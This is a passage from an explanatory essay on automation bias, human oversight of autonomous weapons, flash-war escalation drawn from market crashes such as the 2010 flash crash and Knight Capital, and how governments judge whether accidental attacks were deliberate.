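The navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes or Gettysburg shootings, even though the machine's information on the Vincennes was correct. The training manual told crews that if time was short and they could not get the correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A person who follows that rule will make the same mistake as a computer programmed with it.

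Comparing two accident histories cannot isolate the effect of trust, because the services also differed in other ways. Lauren Kahn, who worked on the CSET comparison, and Michael Horowitz studied trust experimentally in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), testing 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or enemy, and could change their answer after advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

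In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft by the shapes of its wings and tail.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These appear to be percentages of all trials, including those where the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, they estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

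The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably not good evidence that too little trust was much more common than too much, because they seem to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer. If half of the AI's advice was correct, cadets kept their original answer in nearly nine out of ten of the trials where it was correct. Most were probably already right, since cadets had correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

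Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. This makes sense only if the tests covered the conditions in which the system is being used.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between the groups came from military training. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and did much better in the practice rounds. They also knew more about AI. About 14% answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 0.3% of people in the original survey (25 of 9,000). The experiment did not test whether people notice a danger when the machine gives no warning, as when radar missed the drone that killed six soldiers in Kuwait.

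People are much easier to mislead when they cannot check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people take part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemy and half as civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

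Participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, little better than chance. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. When it agreed, which it did at random, people became more confident in the answers they kept.

Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to imitate real military procedures, and nobody told participants whether they or the robot had been right. Their result may have little relevance to an analyst with an hour and several sources, but it is more relevant to someone in the position of the Patriot lieutenant who approved the shot at the Tornado.

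Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Those four all used experts doing tasks that suited their work. Many of the other nine recruited people online who had little knowledge of the task or reason to care about it. The tasks were mostly civilian, so the pattern may not hold in combat.

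Trust also depends on what the machine is advising about. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand morality. Some thought it useful for information but not for moral advice. A supervisor with this attitude might think carefully about whether to attack a military headquarters but accept the machine's identification of the building without checking it.

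Individual psychology is only part of the problem. Israel used software called Lavender to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza. Keating cites reports by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, even though it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. If they are right about that, more sceptical operators might have made little difference without a change in the rules.

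Too little trust can also be dangerous. After the second Patriot shooting in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more missiles came, but Hawley says the order essentially took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile would often have arrived before permission did.

### Petrov and the Chinese ship

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person who doubted a machine. He rejected the Soviet system's missile warning in 1983 because it showed only a few missiles, he knew the system was new, and Soviet ground radars did not confirm the launches. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

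Petrov's reason for doubting the alarm, that a real attack would be larger, did not come from the satellites. He also had minutes to think, because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the same reasoning would not have exposed a false alarm in 1980, when a faulty computer chip led American commanders to report 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brzezinski was about to tell President Carter when the warning centre realised that the alarm was false.

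In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces made plans to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an error made with AI. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that falsely claimed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error did not come from an autonomous weapon, and people read the report before deciding to act on it.

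CNN relied on four unnamed sources. As they described it, the error gained authority in several steps, which Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* sets out:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The genuine secret material may have made its answer more convincing.
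3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report. This added no evidence, but decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable.
4. The report circulated through the military. Its new readers had not seen the exchange with the chatbot and may have assumed that someone had already checked the claim.
5. The military prepared to act. Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air.

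Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. The military then called off the operation, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The second claim is a judgement about what China would have done, and a boarding might have ended without violence. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating adds that it is unclear exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials discovered the error. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

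Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that all this happened under direct human supervision. People could have questioned the claim at every step, but by the time it reached commanders it looked like any other intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

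Petrov knew that his alarm came from a system that could fail, but the document used by the officers preparing to stop the ship may not have shown that a machine was involved. There was also no common standard for checking such material. Intelligence experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* say that different parts of the American government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

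The same thing could happen in a nuclear crisis even if only people can order a launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in warning and intelligence systems may give leaders false confidence in what they are seeing. In the ship's case, there was time for a late check because ships move slowly and a boarding party needs time to prepare. An autonomous weapon that received the same false report might have attacked without that check.

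### What can a person still add?

Scharre describes three roles for people in an attack. An *essential operator* does something the weapon needs in order to work, such as steering it. A *moral agent* judges whether the attack is justified, including whether the target is worth the likely harm to civilians. A *fail-safe* steps in if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes. The officer over Kosovo filled all three roles by steering the bomb, deciding that the target was not worth hitting a church, and turning the bomb away when the picture did not match the plan.

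Software can increasingly replace the essential operator, the person a weapon needs in order to work. A satellite-guided bomb does not need anyone to steer it, but an officer with a live view of the target and a way to abort could still refuse to hit a church. Scharre therefore wants machines to do the precise, fast work while people remain as moral agents and fail-safes.

His main example is the counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, or C-RAM, which protects American bases. Its radars automatically find and follow incoming rounds, and its software marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before pressing a button to authorise the shot.

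Because C-RAM does not fire until the operator approves, a slow response may let a mortar round through. That can kill people on the base, but it does not create a cascade. With a supervised weapon, which keeps firing until it receives a stop command, a slow response leads to more wrong attacks.

C-RAM is a good design for its job, but that job is easier than many others because a mortar round is much harder to mistake for a friendly aircraft than an anti-radiation missile is. Scharre gives no figures for how often operators have refused to fire. If they approve nearly every request within seconds, or see only the radar data, their approval may add little protection against errors. At least 30 countries have similar defences with modes that fire without waiting for human approval.

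Scharre supports his case with chess, where teams of people and computers once beat either alone. He says that when players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human added nothing and could make the team worse. He also expected computers to need less human help as they improved. War involves deception and incomplete information, so people may remain useful for longer than in chess, but having too little time to decide would limit them there too.

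People can also agree on the wrong target. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of American Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that enemy fighters were approaching, so he authorised his soldiers to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that pointed out contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the decision.

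Even an unreliable operator can limit how far an error spreads. Suppose a faulty drone would attack 20 wrong targets in a row if nobody stopped it. An operator must approve each attack but recognises a mistake only one time in five, and then grounds the drone. If each check is independent, the drone makes about four wrong attacks on average instead of 20, even though the operator fails to prevent the first one 80% of the time.

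The benefit of requiring an operator to approve each attack disappears if the operator makes the same mistake every time, perhaps because each picture is misleading in the same way. It also shrinks if requests come too quickly for the operator to examine them properly. If a supervised weapon attacks without asking, even an operator who judges every target correctly has to get a stop command through before the next attack.

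Scharre credits people with preventing the Patriot shootings from becoming mass fratricide. He argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have repeated the Tornado mistake whenever similar conditions arose, and notes that batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. His argument is plausible, but the slow pace of events also helped a great deal. The two shootings were ten days apart, which gave the army time to change its procedures, although the change may have contributed to the second shooting. Fifty drones with a shared flaw could make their first two mistakes seconds apart.

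## What happens when opposing automated systems meet?

In the cascades described so far, the errors stayed on one side and the enemy did nothing. If the enemy's weapons are also automated, they may return fire after a mistaken shot before anyone understands what happened. The first side's weapons would then detect a real attack and respond to it.

Scharre calls fighting that starts or spreads this way a flash war. The name comes from the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour while computers did much of the trading. Defense One (2015) had already applied lessons from the crash to autonomous weapons. Scharre developed the comparison in *Army of None* and in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), where he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the stock market's automatic trading halts.

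### Two swarms in a crisis

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer describe how a flash war might begin. In their scenario, two countries in a severe crisis have swarms of armed drones close to each other. Either swarm could destroy the other within seconds, so a swarm that waits for human approval may not survive to use its weapons. Each side has therefore programmed its drones to react to the first signs of an attack. Then one swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight in a camera image as a rocket flame, and the swarm "counter-attacks". Their earlier essay, *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”*, adds that the first exchange might be small.

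Petrov's false alarm in 1983 apparently came from sunlight too, but there was time for a second check. Altmann and Sauer note that Cold War warning times ranged from about ten minutes for some missiles to several hours for bombers.

Their scenario requires automated weapons on both sides, as they acknowledge. Both men belong to a group that campaigns for arms control of military robots. The scenario is also a thought experiment, and nobody has observed two armed swarms in such a standoff. Leys likewise relied on five constructed scenarios in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*. The main evidence that automated systems can set off runaway reactions in each other comes from markets.

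### What happened in the flash crash?

On 6 May 2010, American markets were already falling, partly because of fears about European debt. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). With some details from *Army of None* and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the sequence in New York time was as follows:

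1. **2:32 pm.** The investment company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A program handled the sale, aiming for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. **The next few minutes.** High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell in a fraction of a second, bought many of the contracts, as did other investors.
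3. **2:41 to 2:44.** The high-frequency traders were now selling as well, and the price fell by about 3%.
4. **Around 2:45.** With few other buyers left, these traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. They traded 27,000 in 14 seconds.
5. **2:45:28.** Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago exchange's software automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds.
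6. **2:45:33.** Trading resumed and the price soon began to recover. By 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the plunge.

Some individual shares did worse. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes.

The selling program was part of a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had arrived.

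Researchers still dispute how much of the crash this loop explains. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern when prices fell. Together with slower traders who played a similar role, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts overall, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had contributed to the crash but had not caused it.

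The American government later blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. But *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) studied the full record of orders and concluded that he was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. It found that orders like his, at prices far from the current one, had almost no effect on later prices, and that the Waddell & Reed sale, in a market where traders were already nervous, was enough to explain the fall.

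Aldrich and colleagues also found that, as prices plunged, a public feed was reporting some trades later and later without marking them as late. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as delayed, and prices began to recover almost immediately. This came just after the five-second halt, so it is unclear whether the halt, the labels or both helped the recovery. The researchers call this finding preliminary.

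The crash is good evidence that automated systems can make a bad situation much worse within minutes. It is weaker evidence that they can create a crisis from nothing, because people had decided to make an exceptionally large sale. Stopping also has different effects in a market and on a battlefield. When traders withdraw because they distrust their data, fewer buyers remain and prices may fall further, whereas a weapon that holds its fire because its data looks wrong reduces the fighting.

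### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Scharre's other financial example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update. A technician copied new code to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched this function on.

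When customers' orders arrived, the eighth server began buying and selling shares to fill them. It should have stopped once each order was complete, but in 2005 engineers had moved the part of the program that kept count and had not retested the old function. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, or about 19,000 per order.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to malfunction in the same way. The firm had also missed a chance to prevent the losses before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error and nobody acted on them.

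*Army of None* compares Knight's failure to a runaway gun and the flash crash to a forest fire. The distinction matters because Knight's software went wrong without an opponent. Its trades affected other firms and contributed to price moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks, but the whole market did not crash. Automated systems can therefore encounter another system's serious error without amplifying it into a general collapse.

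### Why can't anyone halt a war for five seconds?

American markets have had automatic halts, known as circuit breakers, since the crash of 1987. After the flash crash, regulators added them for individual shares. The first version stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In 2012 the SEC introduced a band around each share's recent average price. If the price stays outside the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

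These trading halts are common. Exchanges triggered more than 1,200 on one day in August 2015. The halts give people time to find out what is happening before losses grow, though they do not prevent errors.

An exchange can halt trading because the trades pass through its computers. It can stop every buyer and seller at the same moment, so nobody gains an advantage by ignoring the halt. It can also undo some of the damage. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

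No organisation can halt the automated systems of two opposing armies. Bradford Tousley, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Scharre that "there's no 'time out' in the military". Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics lacks an authority that could enforce shared rules for stopping both sides. If one country switched off its swarm during an exchange, the other swarm might destroy it. Losses such as a sunk ship also cannot be reversed afterwards.

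Each side can still build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, but it stops only that side's fire. Defense One suggested using a person in the loop as the circuit breaker, and the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has argued for military safeguards modelled on those in stock markets.

### When does an exchange grow?

A simple model shows how automatic replies can escalate. Let *g* be the size of a side's reply divided by the size of the attack it answers. If *g* is 1.2 for both sides, ten shots bring 12 in return, and the first side answers those with 14.4. Each round, meaning one reply from each side, multiplies the number of shots by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

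If the two values of *g* multiply to more than 1, the exchange grows with each round. If they multiply to less than 1, it dies out. A side could have a *g* of 1.2 without meaning to escalate. Its rules might call for one shot in reply to each incoming shot, but its sensors might count 12 shots for every 10 fired.

One side can stop the growth by replying with less force. Suppose a side with a *g* of 1.2 fires one shot by mistake. If its opponent's *g* is 0.5, the product of the two values is 0.6, and the exchange ends after fewer than four shots on average, including the first. If the opponent's *g* is 0.8, the product is 0.96, and the exchange still ends, but after about 45 shots on average.

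Two booksellers on Amazon provided a real example in 2011. Once a day, one seller's program set the price of a biology book at 0.9983 times the other's price. A few hours later, the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. The first program always undercut its rival, but the two numbers multiply to about 1.27, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, a $135 book would pass $23 million in just over seven weeks. The price had reached $23,698,655.93 by the time one seller noticed. The sellers had hours to step in between price changes, but that did not help while nobody was watching.

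How much an exchange grows before people can react depends on how long each round takes. If the exchange grows 1.44-fold per round and each round takes two seconds, it goes through 30 rounds in a minute and grows about 56,000-fold. If each round takes five minutes because the weapons have to travel, it grows only 1.44-fold in that time.

Limited ammunition would stop the growth long before it reached 56,000-fold. If each side has 100 missiles and one side fires the first by mistake, both run out during the tenth round, about 20 seconds after the exchange begins. The model is crude because it ignores weapons that the enemy destroys before they can fire. But it suggests that two isolated swarms could use up all their ammunition before a supervisor works out what went wrong.

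The limit is much higher if the swarms can call on other forces. Heather Roff, a researcher on military ethics and technology, told Scharre that she worried less about a single autonomous weapon than about networks of them. She imagined Indian and Pakistani systems patrolling the same border, each allowed to escalate in self-defence and connected to other weapons.

### Why can't militaries test this beforehand?

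In *Army of None*, Scharre describes watching researchers from the US Naval Postgraduate School fly two swarms of ten drones against each other in California, using simulated shots. Every drone ran the same program, which steered it to where it could hit an enemy. In the first fight, the Red swarm had made four kills to the Blue swarm's two when the drones began circling each other and nobody could score. Duane Davis, who designed the software, explained that the drones sometimes reached a stalemate because they were identical.

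The stalemate came from the way the two swarms interacted. Studying either one alone might not have revealed it, but the researchers could test them together because they owned both. The stalemate also shows that automated opponents do not always escalate.

Real rivals keep their software secret, so a military might measure its own *g* quite well and still not know whether the product of the two sides' values is above 1. Its opponent could also change its own *g* overnight with a software update. Altmann and Sauer conclude that militaries cannot test these interactions or train for them in advance.

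It is hard to test how even a single autonomous system will behave in war. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts weapons with self-driving cars. Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads by then, while militaries have very little data from the conditions their weapons will face in a war.

Traders are better placed than either military, because they can run a new program on live market data with its ability to trade switched off. They still have accidents, and those accidents are hard to investigate. Aldrich and colleagues had records of orders from the flash crash timed to the millisecond, but not the programs that had placed them, and researchers were still arguing about the cause six years later. After a clash between swarms, each government would have only its own records and would need to decide much sooner whether the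 other side had attacked on purpose.

### Could an enemy provoke a predictable system?

Sarao made money because he could predict how other traders' programs would respond to his orders. He placed orders that gave a false impression of supply or demand, waited for the price to move, and cancelled them. Even if he did not cause the flash crash, his case shows that people look for ways to exploit automated systems once they understand them.

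An enemy might do the same with weapons. If a country learned that a rival's coastal battery fired at anything approaching faster than a certain speed, it could send cheap decoys until the battery ran out of missiles. It might also steer a decoy so that the battery fired towards a neutral ship, or provoke it into firing first in a crisis and then present its own attack as self-defence. Decoys such as Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers have reportedly worked even when people were choosing the targets.

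A military could make its weapons less predictable, for example by varying when they fire. This would make them harder to exploit but also harder for their own commanders to control. An opponent who could not tell what would set the weapons off might also trigger them by accident.

A third party could provoke both sides at once. If an armed group spoofed the sensors of two rival swarms, each would detect an attack that the other had not made. The two governments would have trouble working out who was responsible, particularly once their own weapons had started firing.

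### Are weapons too slow for a flash war?

Tousley thought stock trading was a "great analogy" for the unexpected side effects of complex machines, but he was not worried about a flash war. Trades happen in millionths of a second, while even a hypersonic missile might need 20 minutes to fly 700 miles. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where a bad event can happen in milliseconds.

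His objection is strong for weapons that travel a long way, but it has two limits. First, some weapons are close to their targets, and a small missile flying at 500 metres a second covers a kilometre in two seconds. Second, an automated system can fire back before the enemy's missile arrives. If it launches as soon as it detects the enemy's launch, both sides might launch within seconds of each other, even if the missiles take 20 minutes to arrive. People could use those minutes to prevent damage only if they could still abort the missiles.

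A flash war also requires people to have given machines permission to fire back. This makes it less likely, since a government can withhold that permission or limit it to defence against incoming missiles. But permission given in advance can turn out to be wrong. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American leaders decided to attack if the Soviet Union shot down an American reconnaissance plane. When it did, they changed their minds. Scharre (2019) argues from this case that an autonomous system could work perfectly and still escalate a crisis by carrying out a decision that leaders no longer wanted.

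Governments announce some military responses in advance. In 2013, after a Chinese drone flew over islands that both China and Japan claim, Japan said it would shoot down drones that entered its territory. China replied that it would treat this as an act of war and "strike back". As long as people carry out these policies, either government can reconsider after the first shot. If both governments had programmed the policies into weapons, one stray drone could start an exchange of fire.

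In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Scharre said that commanders can give people vague instructions, such as to defend themselves without starting a war. He doubted that AI would understand the consequences as people do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that language models could be trained to be cautious and to consider the stakes. Such models might well handle a vague order better than older software. But if waiting might mean losing its weapons, even a cautious system has to decide within seconds, and its owners cannot make the enemy's system cautious too.

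Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the risk of rapid fratricide discourages militaries from making weapons fully autonomous. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers generally want people in the loop. At the time of the interview, most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled and did not operate as swarms.

Competition could weaken the preference for human control. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that it might have to reconsider if a competitor delegated more. Each side could then remove human checks because it feared the other was about to do so.

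Scharre thinks it might take several decades for the pace of large-scale war to exceed human control. A December 2026 editorial in *The Economist*, which Infobae published in Spanish, predicts that drones will soon choose their own targets and cooperate in swarms, and warns that two forces equipped with AI might escalate too quickly for people to stop them. Both could be right if small clashes between automated systems become possible well before machines can run a whole war. There is no sign that the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 were reacting to automated weapons on the other side.

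### Where does the comparison fit best?

The comparison with the flash crash is weakest for long-range weapons that people control. Ships and bombers take hours to move into position, and their crews can ask for instructions or turn back.

Missile defence is very fast, but it usually lacks the feedback. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile harms nothing else, so the enemy has little reason to respond, and *g* is close to zero. This changes if the system shoots down a crewed aircraft by mistake, or if it automatically fires at the place an attack came from, as Altmann and Sauer say some advanced systems already do.

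Cyber operations come closest to the speed of trading. Rodriguez, summarising her interview with Scharre, writes that cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed, while logistics slow down physical war. Some cyberattacks also aren't limited by a supply of munitions, as missile attacks are. In 2007, during Estonia's dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, more than a million hijacked computers flooded Estonian websites with up to four million requests a second. The attacks continued on and off for two weeks.

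But the hijacked computers were spread around the world. An automatic counter-attack would have hit their owners, most of whom probably did not know their machines were involved. The two-sided loop might then end, because the counter-attack would miss the real attacker, while the harm spread to countries outside the dispute. A cyber exchange would kill people directly only if it reached something like a power station or a weapon.

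Among physical weapons, close-range swarms best fit the pattern of accidental escalation between automated systems. Opposing swarms could fire at each other within seconds, each side would have a reason not to wait, and neither could know how the other's software would respond. If the swarms had no link to other forces, they might run out of missiles and stop fighting in less than a minute. The two governments would then have to work out what had happened and decide whether to retaliate.

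## Would an accidental attack lead to war?

Once two swarms have run out of missiles, people decide whether the fighting continues. People would also decide what to do after a one-sided accident, such as a country's patrol drones sinking a neighbour's coastguard boat by mistake. The neighbour's government would have to notice the attack, find out who carried it out, judge whether it was deliberate and choose a response, perhaps within hours. Autonomy affects each of these steps, but it does not always make war more likely.

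### Who fired, and did they mean to?

The owners of an autonomous weapon with no radio link may not know that it has fired, whereas when a pilot fires at the wrong ship, somebody on the attacking side knows about the shot. The Ukrainian unit that reportedly tested such quadcopters near Bakhmut had to send piloted drones over the area to see what the quadcopters had hit. In the coastguard example, the neighbour might discover the attack first and complain. The other government might deny it in good faith until divers brought up pieces of its drone. It would then be harder to believe that government when it said the attack was an accident. False denials can also damage a government's credibility when no autonomous weapon is involved, as happened when Iran denied for three days that it had shot down Flight 752.

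The neighbour might also blame the wrong country. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Early reports suggested that Russia had fired it, which would have meant an attack on a NATO member. The next day, Polish and NATO leaders said the probable cause was a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Cheap autonomous drones could make such cases harder to settle, because they have no crew to capture, they may send no radio signals to trace, and anyone can buy many of their parts. But they also leave wreckage, which a crewed aircraft that returns to base does not. Ukrainian officials said they could read the code in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

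If the neighbour identifies the right country, it still has to decide whether to believe that the attack was a machine's error. Two real cases suggest that the answer depends on the circumstances. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. It crashed without killing anyone. India took two days to acknowledge the launch, and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. A single missile with no apparent warhead would have made little sense as an attack, so the explanation was easy to believe. It was also incomplete, as India later dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures.

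China was much less willing to believe the United States in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three Chinese journalists. The American government said its planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had used outdated maps. Chinese officials rejected this account, and crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing. China still did not respond with force, so a government can disbelieve an explanation without going to war.

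A government that had attacked on purpose could also blame its software, so blaming software is weak evidence that an attack was an accident. Actions are better evidence if they would hurt a country that was planning a war. The attacking country could, for example, ground every drone of the same type or let the victim's engineers examine the drone's records. But those records might reveal how the weapon recognises targets, and the victim might suspect that someone had forged them. A country could also fake a malfunction to test a rival's defences. This trick would become more convincing as real malfunctions became more common.

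Many simultaneous attacks would be harder to explain as an accident than a single attack. Petrov doubted his alarm in 1983 partly because it showed so few missiles. By the same reasoning, a government might think an accidental attack was deliberate if a shared flaw caused a whole fleet of drones to fire.

Suppose the neighbour's government thinks there is a 20% chance that any attack at this point would be deliberate, or odds of 1 to 4. Then drones attack ten of its boats within a minute. The government believes that half of all deliberate attacks would look like this, but only one accident in 100. A deliberate attack is therefore 50 times as likely as an accident to look like this, so the odds that the attack was deliberate rise to 50 to 4, a probability of about 93%.

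That conclusion depends on treating accidents as isolated events. If the government's advisers knew that all the drones ran the same software, they might expect one accident in five to look like this. The odds would then rise to only 2.5 to 4, a probability of about 38%. But militaries keep the details of their weapons secret, so the victim may be unable to tell which estimate is right.

Officials would also look for signs of a planned attack, such as ships leaving port or troops moving towards the border. In a calm period, the absence of these signs would suggest an accident, but in a crisis both sides may already have made such preparations. Looking for signs can also mislead officials. In the 1980s the Soviet Union ran Operation RYaN, an intelligence programme that watched for a surprise nuclear attack by tracking signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Scharre points out that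 surprise attacks are too rare for people or AI systems to learn reliably which signs precede them.

Even a government that believes the attack was an accident may respond with force. Scharre warns that if an accident killed troops, public anger could make it hard for leaders to back down. A faulty drone is also as dangerous to the neighbour's remaining boats as a hostile one, so the neighbour might bomb the drones' base to prevent further accidents. The country that owns the drones would then have suffered a deliberate attack on its own territory.

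### Has an accident ever started a war?

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there are no known cases of accidental war, and that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. They find historical examples of unintended escalation, but they use that term to include inadvertent escalation.

Countries have avoided war even after some serious accidents. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and called it a mistake, and the United States accepted this. It helped that the two governments were on fairly good terms, because both opposed Iran. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew after they made an emergency landing on Hainan. The two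 governments settled the matter through diplomacy.

Governments also seem reluctant to start wars out of fear. A pre-emptive war is one that a country starts because it believes an enemy is about to attack. The political scientist Dan Reiter found only three since 1816, in a 1995 article that Horowitz and colleagues cite. Leaders who already wanted a war might use a mistaken attack as a pretext, but the mistake would not then have caused an unwanted war.

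Nuclear weapons give governments another reason to be careful. Horowitz and colleagues note that nuclear-armed countries have spent vast sums on preventing unintended escalation because they know how badly it could end. Automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and in nuclear operations it could help prevent escalation by processing warnings faster and giving leaders more time to decide.

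The Cuban Missile Crisis is perhaps the most worrying case. Soviet officers shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow, so for the Soviet leadership this was accidental escalation. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports that the shootdown nearly triggered American strikes on the island's air defences. President Kennedy said that the United States should destroy the missile sites if they fired on more aircraft, so a second unauthorised shot could have had much worse consequences than the first. The Soviet leadership had time to tell its officers to stop, but a fleet of autonomous weapons with a shared flaw might fire the second shot within seconds.

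The lack of accidental wars makes it unlikely that each serious incident carries a high risk of war, but it is compatible with a risk of 1% per incident. Suppose there have been 50 incidents serious enough to start a war. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, there would be about a 60% chance of getting through all 50 without one. With a 5% chance per incident, that would fall to about 8%. If autonomous weapons caused five such incidents a year, a 1% risk would mean one war every 20 years on average.

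The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 support both sides of the argument, because each involved a failure that could have been disastrous, and each time people found the mistake. But they are an imperfect guide to accidental attacks, because officers can dismiss a false alarm once they check and find no missiles. If an accidental attack sinks a boat and kills its crew, checking confirms the losses, and officers still have to find out whether the attack was intentional.

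### What happens when people play it out?

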